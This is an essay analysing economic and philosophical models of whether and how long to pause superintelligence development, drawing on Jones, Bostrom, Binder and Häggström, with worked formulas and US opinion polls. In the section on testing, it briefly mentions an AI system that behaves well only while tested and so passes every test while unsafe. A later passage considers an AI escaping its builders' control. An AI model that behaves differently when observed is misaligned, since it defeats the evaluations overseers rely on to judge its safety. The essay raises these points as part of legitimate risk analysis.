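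In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind this last result contained an error. It had found local optima, which are better than similar answers but not necessarily the best overall. Such a search can stop at no pause because a one-month pause is worse, even if a ten-year pause would be better. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed, so people shouldn't cite that table as evidence against pausing.

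Jones's own second model can be surprisingly favourable to a pause. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth, and the one-off risk is 3%. That is below the 4.9% cutoff, so a planner who had to choose between running the AI and stopping for ever should run it, for an expected welfare of 0.97 × 341.7 = 331.4. Waiting a year, with ordinary 2% growth in the meantime, gives

5.95 + 335.1 × (1 − new risk),

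where 5.95 is the welfare from the year of waiting. This exceeds 331.4 if the new risk is below about 2.86%. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by just 0.14 percentage points. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the risk has to fall by about 0.6 points, because some people would die during the year whom the AI would have saved.

This calculation favours pausing much more than Houlden's six-month result does. The two use different growth rates and spread the risk differently over time, and Houlden warns against taking his numbers literally. But both show that a risk below Jones's cutoff isn't necessarily worth taking, because it might be possible to reduce the risk first with little loss. Houlden adds that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

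### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, so it could be spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, at 5 to 10% of income a year.

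For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the covid pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but it suggests that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a fairly small risk of death.

The $100,000 is what removing the risk would be worth, and safety spending might remove very little of it. Jones therefore derives a formula for the best share of income to spend, s:

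s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a V of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. In its main case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Even 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year,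 according to Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones.

These estimates give no weight to future generations, which makes Jones's case for spending more cautious. If he counts just one future generation the size of today's population, the main figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. A more serious weakness is that he guesses how effective the spending would be. No one has shown that $300 billion a year would buy much more safety than $30 billion.

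In his slides, Jones lists slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow AI, such as medical tools, among the possible ways to reduce the risk. The benefits given up under a restriction are then a form of safety spending. A government could compare a pause with spending the same amount in other ways, such as on safety research while development continues, and choose whichever reduces the risk more.

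These calculations describe what a single planner would choose for everyone, but AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Jones explains in the interview. Each would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are. A company that stops on its own gives up its profits and still faces most of the risk. Governments would have to change those incentives to carry out the planner's choice. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, or international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

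## Deciding how long to wait

The planner in Jones's model chooses whether to run a dangerous AI and for how many years. In other models, people can launch superintelligence on any date they like, and the problem is to find the best date.

The simplest rule for picking the launch date comes from a 2021 model, which Bostrom credits to Binder. In the model, a nuclear war or another catastrophe may wipe out humanity before it launches superintelligence, or the superintelligence may do so when launched. If S is the chance of surviving until the launch and A is the chance that the launch goes well, humanity survives both dangers with probability S × A. Waiting raises A, because safety research continues, but lowers S.

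Binder's rule is to wait until the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose A is 80% and another year of research would raise it to 82%. That is a proportional gain of 2.5%, so waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of extinction from other causes that year is below 2.5%.

If the launch risk shrinks at a steady rate r and the background hazard is h, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches h/(h + r). With the launch risk falling by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. If the hazard were 1% a year, they should accept a launch risk of about 9%. A government that expected to be destroyed in a war would face a high h, so it might launch at a risk that everyone else considered too high.

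### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom's model has nearly the same structure, but the background danger is that everyone alive today will die of something. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her, but the disease will kill her if it isn't treated. If she waits, she may get a better surgeon or may die first. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which he thinks is wrong because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He counts only people alive now, not future generations.

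He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens expected life when

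(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97% passes. If success raised remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The limit therefore depends mostly on the size of the assumed benefit. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence would stop ageing has accepted most of the argument for the 97% limit. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, because 1,400 years of expected life then count as only about 33 years today, and 40 years count as 18.

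### The formula for the best date

The next model lets the planner wait. It needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10% of itself each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

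A launch after t years carries a risk of pe^(−rt), and a person has a chance of e^(−m₀t) of living to see it. Expected remaining life is the years lived before the launch plus the years a successful launch would bring:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁.

Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives

pe^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The right-hand side is the risk at which to launch. If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's formula with the death rate in place of the extinction hazard. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

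t* = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

With 10% yearly progress, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But the average person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and launching would have saved them in about four out of five of those cases, so waiting would raise their risk of death by about as much as the research would lower it. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to 18.6% if the starting risk p is 50%, and about eight months if p is 20%.

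If the risk starts at 20%, waiting eight months makes little difference. Launching today gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and the wait adds less than one year. If the risk starts at 50%, the 9.4-year wait is well worth it, because it raises expected life from 700 years to about 910.

The same formula shows how far the answer depends on the assumed lifespan. The table uses 10% yearly progress throughout.

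| Remaining life after success | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at which to launch, if people can wait | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 years | 17% | 3.2% | 17.4 years | 26.1 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15.3% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

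The first row is roughly what people would gain if AI halved the death rate at every age. For that, they should wait decades.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have favoured immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point. But the last two rows show that a larger number would not have had that effect when safety improves at 10% a year. Once life is very long, making it longer hardly changes the best date, because a person still has to live until the launch and then survive it. The result depends more on the assumption that superintelligence will stop ageing at all.

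### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate. Next, he supposes that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. Finally, he allows for people valuing each extra year less when they already expect many. The table, taken from his results, gives the best wait in four cases.

| | 20% risk, 10% yearly progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress |
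|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the discount rate and expectations about life afterwards barely affect how long to wait, because a few years remove most of the danger whatever people's values are. When safety improves slowly, the recommended wait ranges from zero to 29 years depending on those assumptions. A government that thought safety was improving slowly could justify almost any date by adjusting them.

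A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If life after the launch is longer but no better, discounting reduces the value of the extra years, which favours waiting. If life is also much better, an impatient person wants it to start sooner. In the 50% case with 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when life is no better, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years when life is twice as good.

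For risk aversion, Bostrom uses the utility curve

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is discounted, quality-adjusted years of life. He takes γ = 0.26 from research on how people value length of life. (Jones's γ measured something different, how quickly extra income loses its value.) Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With γ = 0.26, a person would refuse that bet, but would accept a 40% chance of death for the same prize. Plenty of people would refuse that too, so his curve may be too bold for a decision made on everybody's behalf.

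Even with this adjustment, the best launch date in the model can carry an alarming level of risk. If the risk starts at 50%, it is 4% on that date if safety improves by half each year, 21% if safety improves by 10%, and 48% if safety improves by 1%.

### The case for a short, late pause

So far safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress will come in a burst once AGI exists, because researchers will have the real system to study and can use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to guess which methods will carry over from weaker models. Amodei similarly said that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

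Bostrom divides the time after AGI arrives into four stages. For the first 0.3 years, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year. It falls by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and by 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 50% drops to 35% by the end of the first stage and 26% by the end of the second.

If AGI is available now and the slower rate applies in the third stage, the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk starts at 1%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

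The lengths of these pauses depend mainly on the lengths he chose for the stages, which end after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. In his table of eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, a pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of them it ends exactly when a stage does. If the second stage lasted five years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be about four years instead of 1.3, leaving risk aversion aside. Nobody has data on how long the burst would last, so "short" is more an assumption here than a finding.

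The best order of events depends less on those numbers. A month of waiting adds more safety during the burst than before it or long after it. Bostrom therefore favours moving fast to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 10% a year until then, and the risk today is 20%. A planner who could bring AGI forward would do best to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule.

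### Letting tests set the date

A fixed date makes sense only if people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops that assumption in his last model. The risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the true risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) then lowers the estimate to 24% if the system passes or raises it to 64% if it fails. The planner launches or keeps working, depending on the results so far.

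If AGI is available now and progress in the third stage is slow, the planner waits an average of 1.4 years when the true risk started at 1%, and 8.9 years when it started at 99%. Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With faster progress in the third stage, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk at launch slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner does better with testing than with the best fixed date in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6%.

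Bostrom notes that real tests could be worth more than this, because they also show researchers what to fix. They could also be worth less. His model treats each test as independent, so several passes in a row are strong evidence of safety. But a system that behaves well only during testing may pass every test and still be unsafe. Tests are also useful only if whoever is in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

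### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

The harshest criticism of the go/no-go result builds on a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people would otherwise expect. Almost everybody would find this deal monstrous, yet the calculation is the same as for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter added that the launch is arguably worse, because the deal leaves survivors who could rebuild.

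Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although he had headed his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk". He wrote that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that his later models allow for diminishing returns to extra years of life. He also argued that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the deal leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

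The commenter answered that people would still launch at high risk under the later models. In the basic timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by 5% a year, people launch when it reaches 32%, although waiting a few more decades would remove most of the remaining risk.

Bostrom is right about how little the model shows, but the comparison exposes a weakness in the method. The average can be the same whether everyone gains a little or a few people gain enormously and the rest die, so it can't show that a launch is permissible. Another commenter found a related problem with the surgery analogy. A patient decides for herself and may care about things other than the length and quality of her life, whereas in Bostrom's models a planner decides for everyone. Bostrom answered that the analysis can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as a doctor's estimate can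 inform a patient. That's fair, but people couldn't refuse a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

### Doubts about the lifespan and the death rate

In the models, everyone gets the longer life. One commenter suggested that it might go only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, which would raise the average from 40 years to about 40.0005, so almost no risk would be worth taking. In a less extreme case, where a tenth of the world's people got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the go/no-go limit would still be 77%, although the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for no gain.

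Others objected that Bostrom left out fates worse than death. If a launch left people alive in permanent servitude, their long lives would count against launching. If a year of servitude is as bad as a year of the good outcome is good, a 10% chance of servitude lowers the go/no-go limit on extinction risk from 97% to 77%. In the other direction, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of misalignment could be higher than the chance of extinction in his tables.

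People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary deaths nearly stopped when AGI arrived, the best pause from 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. A commenter correctly objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he admits it could push the date back considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that more of it would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. Exempting medical AI from restrictions would therefore reduce the harm of delay if that AI helps people live longer.

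The death rate is a more serious problem. Bostrom chose 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are fairly young and unlikely to die soon. The 2.5% rate therefore overstates the harm of a short delay about threefold, though it doesn't affect the go/no-go rule, which uses only average remaining life.

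Changing only the annual death rate in the formula, to 0.75%, lowers the risk at which to launch from 18.6% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The longer wait gives people a better chance of reaching the new era than the 80% they would have if they launched now. After 11 years, about 92% of them are still alive and the launch succeeds 94% of the time, so their overall chance is about 86%.

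A commenter who recoded the model had reached a similar wait by asking how long people could delay AI if they gave up 10% of their expected life for future generations. At a starting risk of 20%, the answer was 11 years. With a realistic death rate, people would choose to wait about that long for their own sakes.

### Why the rate of safety progress matters so much

Assuming that risk falls by a steady percentage simplifies the mathematics, but it implies that research can eventually remove nearly all of the danger. If half of a 50% risk instead came from problems that no research can solve, and the other half shrank by 10% a year, the best wait in the basic model would fall from 9.4 to 5.6 years, and people would launch at a risk of 39%.

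Pessimism about safety research can therefore bring the launch forward, because waiting achieves less. But it can also push the launch back, because the danger takes longer to remove. From a 50% risk, cutting yearly progress from 50% to 10% lengthens the best wait in the basic model from 3.9 to 9.4 years, while cutting it to 1% removes the wait altogether. If the planner expects no progress at all, the go/no-go limit decides the matter: launch at once below it, and never above it. A risk of 50% with no progress means launching at once in the basic model. With 3% discounting, which puts the limit at 44%, it means never. The longest finite waits come where the risk is high and progress is slow but not hopeless. (One such entry in Bostrom's basic table is a misprint, which the same commenter found. For a risk of 95% and 1% yearly progress, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

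Here, a planner who repeated the calculation every year would get a shorter delay each time, because the risk falls during the wait. After one year of a 9.4-year wait, the risk is down from 50% to 45%, and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years. This answers another commenter's worry that the planner would always get the same delay and never launch.

The rate of progress also depends, as Houlden noted, on how much people invest in safety research during the wait. It's often easier to work out how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the higher of two median risk estimates was 10%. If that is the risk today, a one-year delay has to cut it by about 2.2 percentage points to break even in Bostrom's basic model, or by about 0.6 points with the actual death rate. Nobody has measured whether a year of research reduces the risk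 by either amount.

### Who could carry out the pause

Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. No planner controls the date, and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, it might start too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when a pause would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders could check it.

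He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so one company alone could not pause for the 1.3 years that many of his scenarios call for. Governments could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that it becomes permanent. As a middle option, he suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

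The advice to move fast to AGI is risky if nobody has secured the pause beforehand. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today, rushing to AGI and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk to 10.5%. Without the rush, five years of ordinary safety research would lower it to 11.8% with no pause. If people rush and competition then prevents the pause, they launch AGI at a 20% risk.

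## Choosing whose benefits count

Bostrom's timing models count only people alive now, and the best delay in them is usually short. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that people should accept an enormous delay if it made extinction even slightly less likely.

### From lost seconds to millions of years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which a more advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling those stars loses 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about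 10²⁹ lives per second.

A utilitarian wants the largest possible total of well-being, so these numbers seem to make speed more important than anything else. But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses a tiny part of the future and an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Let T be the number of years for which people could use the stars, D the length of the delay, and Δp the fall in the probability of catastrophe. If every year of the future is worth the same, the delay loses a fraction D/T of its value and the lower risk gains a fraction of about Δp. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

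D < Δp × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. With T at one billion years and Δp at one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years, and a larger T makes it longer. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in 100 million.

The result depends on counting distant people as much as people alive today, but not on simulated minds, because the formula no longer includes the number of people per star. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds with some discounting of the future. At 3% a year, though, a one-year delay loses 2.96% of the future's value, so it would have to cut the risk by nearly three percentage points to make up for that.

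This reasoning doesn't support every pause, either. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically limit what intelligent life can become. If humanity needs advanced AI to reach other stars, a permanent pause would fit that definition. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 3% chance of becoming permanent would then do more harm than good.

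### Opposite verdicts from the same facts

In the same paper, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He puts this loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

He then allows at least a 1% chance that new medicine will let some people now alive survive long enough to benefit. If extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, even that small chance could be worth a huge amount to them. To benefit, they would need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety, whereas one who counts all possible people should always choose safety.

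One opponent of delay, an effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), gives an example in which a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduction would save 82 million lives on average. But about 62 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented every death, the pause would result in 620 million deaths. On those assumptions, the pause is a terrible choice for people alive today, but for someone who counts all future people, its benefit is a million times greater than its harm.

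The person-affecting conclusion changes if AI does less for medicine. In the middle case for cancer, AI saves 375,000 lives a year, so a ten-year delay means 3.75 million more deaths. The table gives the break-even risk reduction for a ten-year pause.

| Whose benefits count, and what AI would do | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| All possible people, over a billion years | 0.000001 percentage points |
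| People alive now, if AI prevents 375,000 deaths a year | 0.05 points |
| People alive now, if AI prevents all deaths | 7.6 points |

So the person-affecting view favours developing AI quickly only if AI would save a huge number of lives or waiting would barely reduce the risk. Someone who holds that view but expects only modest medical gains has good reason to support a pause.

Many people find both views partly right. Bostrom notes that mixed views could support either policy, depending on what else they include. One way to handle moral uncertainty is to multiply the value at stake under each view by the probability that the view is correct. The impersonal view then nearly always outweighs the other, because even a one-in-a-million chance that it is correct, multiplied by 10²⁸ or more lives, far exceeds 620 million. But it seems wrong for people to base their choices on a theory they barely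 believe, and there is no agreed way to compare a life gained under one theory with one gained under another.

A second method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Impersonal delegates would give up very little by letting medicine advance quickly, as long as it didn't add to the risk. Person-affecting delegates would mind a long pause much less if medical AI were exempt. The two groups could agree to pause the most dangerous systems and put more money into research on ageing. This method seems better because neither side has to lose what it cares about most.

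### Whether AI successors would count

The effective altruist who gave the example of the ten-year pause also denies that the usual case for delay is utilitarian. That case rests on the claims that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed and that delaying AI reduces that risk. He accepts the first claim for an asteroid that would destroy all complex life. But AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count their well-being too. He concludes that people who treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike are giving special value to the human species, which utilitarians are not supposed to do.

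He agrees that the death of everyone alive would be a disaster for them. But he compares it with the way each generation dies and another takes its place, and says the remaining choice is about the interests of existing people, who may gain from faster AI development. He also grants that someone could build a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or pursue worse goals, though he thinks few people have tried.

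The best reply is that the argument works only if AI successors would be worth almost exactly as much as human ones, or more. Suppose a future run by AI is worth a fraction a of one run by people. Preventing a takeover then gains only 1 − a of the future's value, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to (1 − a) × 10 million years. If a is 0.9, that is still a million years. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk by one point would be worthwhile unless a were above 0.999999.

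The critic would answer that *a* could as easily be above 1 as below it, since nobody knows what such a civilisation would be like. There are two reasons to expect a lower figure. The first is that future people will share genes and culture with us, so they will probably care about many of the same things, and there is less reason to expect this of an AI that has escaped its builders' control. The critic responds that AIs learn from human writing and so wouldn't have arbitrary goals. The second reason, which is harder to answer, is that people can't reverse a takeover. If they stay in control, they can still create AI minds with good lives later, once they understand consciousness better.

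A person can also oppose human extinction without being a utilitarian. Some people think they have inherited duties to those who come after them, and others simply value humanity. The critic accepts that these views are coherent but doubts that most people put the species first. He suggests they would prefer a century of happy life followed by peaceful extinction to two years of misery followed by a new set of humans. He is probably right, but this shows only that people also care about other things. They could still accept a few years' delay to keep humanity going.

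### Häggström's objection to the timing paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is shocked that Bostrom, long a leading voice on existential risk, has written a paper that mostly favours moving quickly. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that people should build superintelligence soon, and the modest one is that they should do so if only existing people matter, a limit Bostrom states openly in the paper.

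The shift is smaller than Häggström suggests, because the 2003 paper had already said that a person-affecting view should lead people to emphasise speed. But Häggström has a point about the presentation, since Bostrom states without qualification in his conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. A reader could easily take that as Bostrom's overall judgement.

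Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures the length and quality of people's lives and mostly ignores what they want. He cares about future generations, and the calculation doesn't account for this. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out, since they aren't at risk of dying before the launch.

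In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom defended his choice of view by pointing out that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, and that they leave large debts to later generations. He said that "benefit existing citizens" describes their behaviour less badly than "benefit all possible future people equally". He added that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

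His description of governments is fair, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight. Another participant replied that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone already alive went on to have a happy life. On a strict person-affecting view that counts only well-being, nothing would be wrong with this. A more realistic model would give future people some weight, and even a small weight favours longer waits.

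### Who gains from speed among the living

People alive today also have conflicting interests. Waiting a year improves someone's chance of living to benefit from superintelligence only if it reduces the risk from launching it by more than about their chance of dying that year. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying before he turns 45, or 0.2% a year. An 85-year-old man's chance is about 10% a year. If a year of safety research cuts the risk by two percentage points, the younger man should want to wait and the older man should not.

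Bostrom expects sick people to prefer speed for the same reason. Poor people also have less to lose if their lives are hard, and more to gain from abundance, which fits Jones's finding that they may rationally accept more risk. They tend to die sooner, too. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in remaining years of life is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

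He then adds priority to the worst off, the principle that a given benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose a delay benefits the young by 10 units and harms the old by 8. If everyone counts equally, the delay is worthwhile. If the old are worse off and their losses count one and a half times as much, the harm counts as 12 and the delay is no longer worthwhile.

Older people have fewer years left but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on how one counts. Bostrom rejects judging this by the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it. He finds it more sensible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest total lives,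 because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. Comparing total lifespans therefore also gives priority mostly to older people.

The "full cup" view, by contrast, holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living well beyond 70 adds little. If so, a 1,400-year life is worth far less than in the models, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, so people should wait much longer before launching. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

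That is a good answer to the claim that life after 70 has little value. But his case for speed has another weakness, because he decides who is worst off by how people would fare without AI. If a launch fails, the worst-off people are the small children it kills, who had only a few years of life. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off should give those deaths extra weight, which favours waiting.

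### Whether the benefits would reach them

Very old people would benefit from faster AI development only if treatments arrived quickly. Trials and approval take about 12 years on average, so most people who are 85 today will die before they can receive a drug that AI discovers tomorrow. Unless AI greatly shortens trials, the people who would lose most from a one-year delay are now in their sixties and seventies.

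The main obstacle for the poor is access to treatment. Combination drugs for HIV sharply reduced deaths in rich countries from 1996, but most African patients still couldn't get them ten years later. If AI's cures spread as slowly, getting them to poor countries a year sooner would help patients there as much as avoiding a one-year pause, without raising the risk of extinction. Anyone who argues for faster AI development on behalf of the poor should therefore say who will pay for the treatment.

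AI already reaches some groups more than others. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 37% of Americans aged 60 and over said they used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 58% or 59% in each younger group. Usage is a poor measure of medical benefits, because a patient can benefit from a new drug without using a chatbot. But the gap suggests that the everyday benefits go mostly to younger people, who could more easily wait for them.

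Poorer people also have reason to fear losses. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 worry about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% in households earning more.

### What people say they want

Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who at least asks his passengers, AI companies have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking.

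Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this rule can't apply to a whole society, because one person could then veto any large project. He calls instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

In polls, Americans consistently favour slower AI development. An AP-NORC survey in late September 2026 found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,051 adults the same month, most wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted it stopped completely, partly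 because they hoped for medical breakthroughs.

The wording of a poll question affects the size of the majority that favors slowing AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In another 2025 poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Few people will say they prefer mistakes, so the second question probably exaggerates support for a slowdown. Neither question mentioned patients who might die if progress were delayed.

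If people's survey answers matched Bostrom's account of their interests, older people would favor faster AI development and younger people would favor waiting. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey that fits this pattern slightly, with 70% of people under 30 saying "too fast" compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But Tech Newsday reports the reverse. There, 79% of people over 65 said "too quickly", the highest share of any age group. The 2025 poll in The Daily Beast also found that 91% of Boomers supported slower development, compared with 74% of Gen Z.

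In all these polls, most older people want caution. Bostrom anticipates this and notes that what people say they want may not match their interests, because they may expect fewer benefits, care about their grandchildren or misjudge what is good for them. That may be true, but anyone who calls for speed for the sake of the old is still overriding what most of them say they want.

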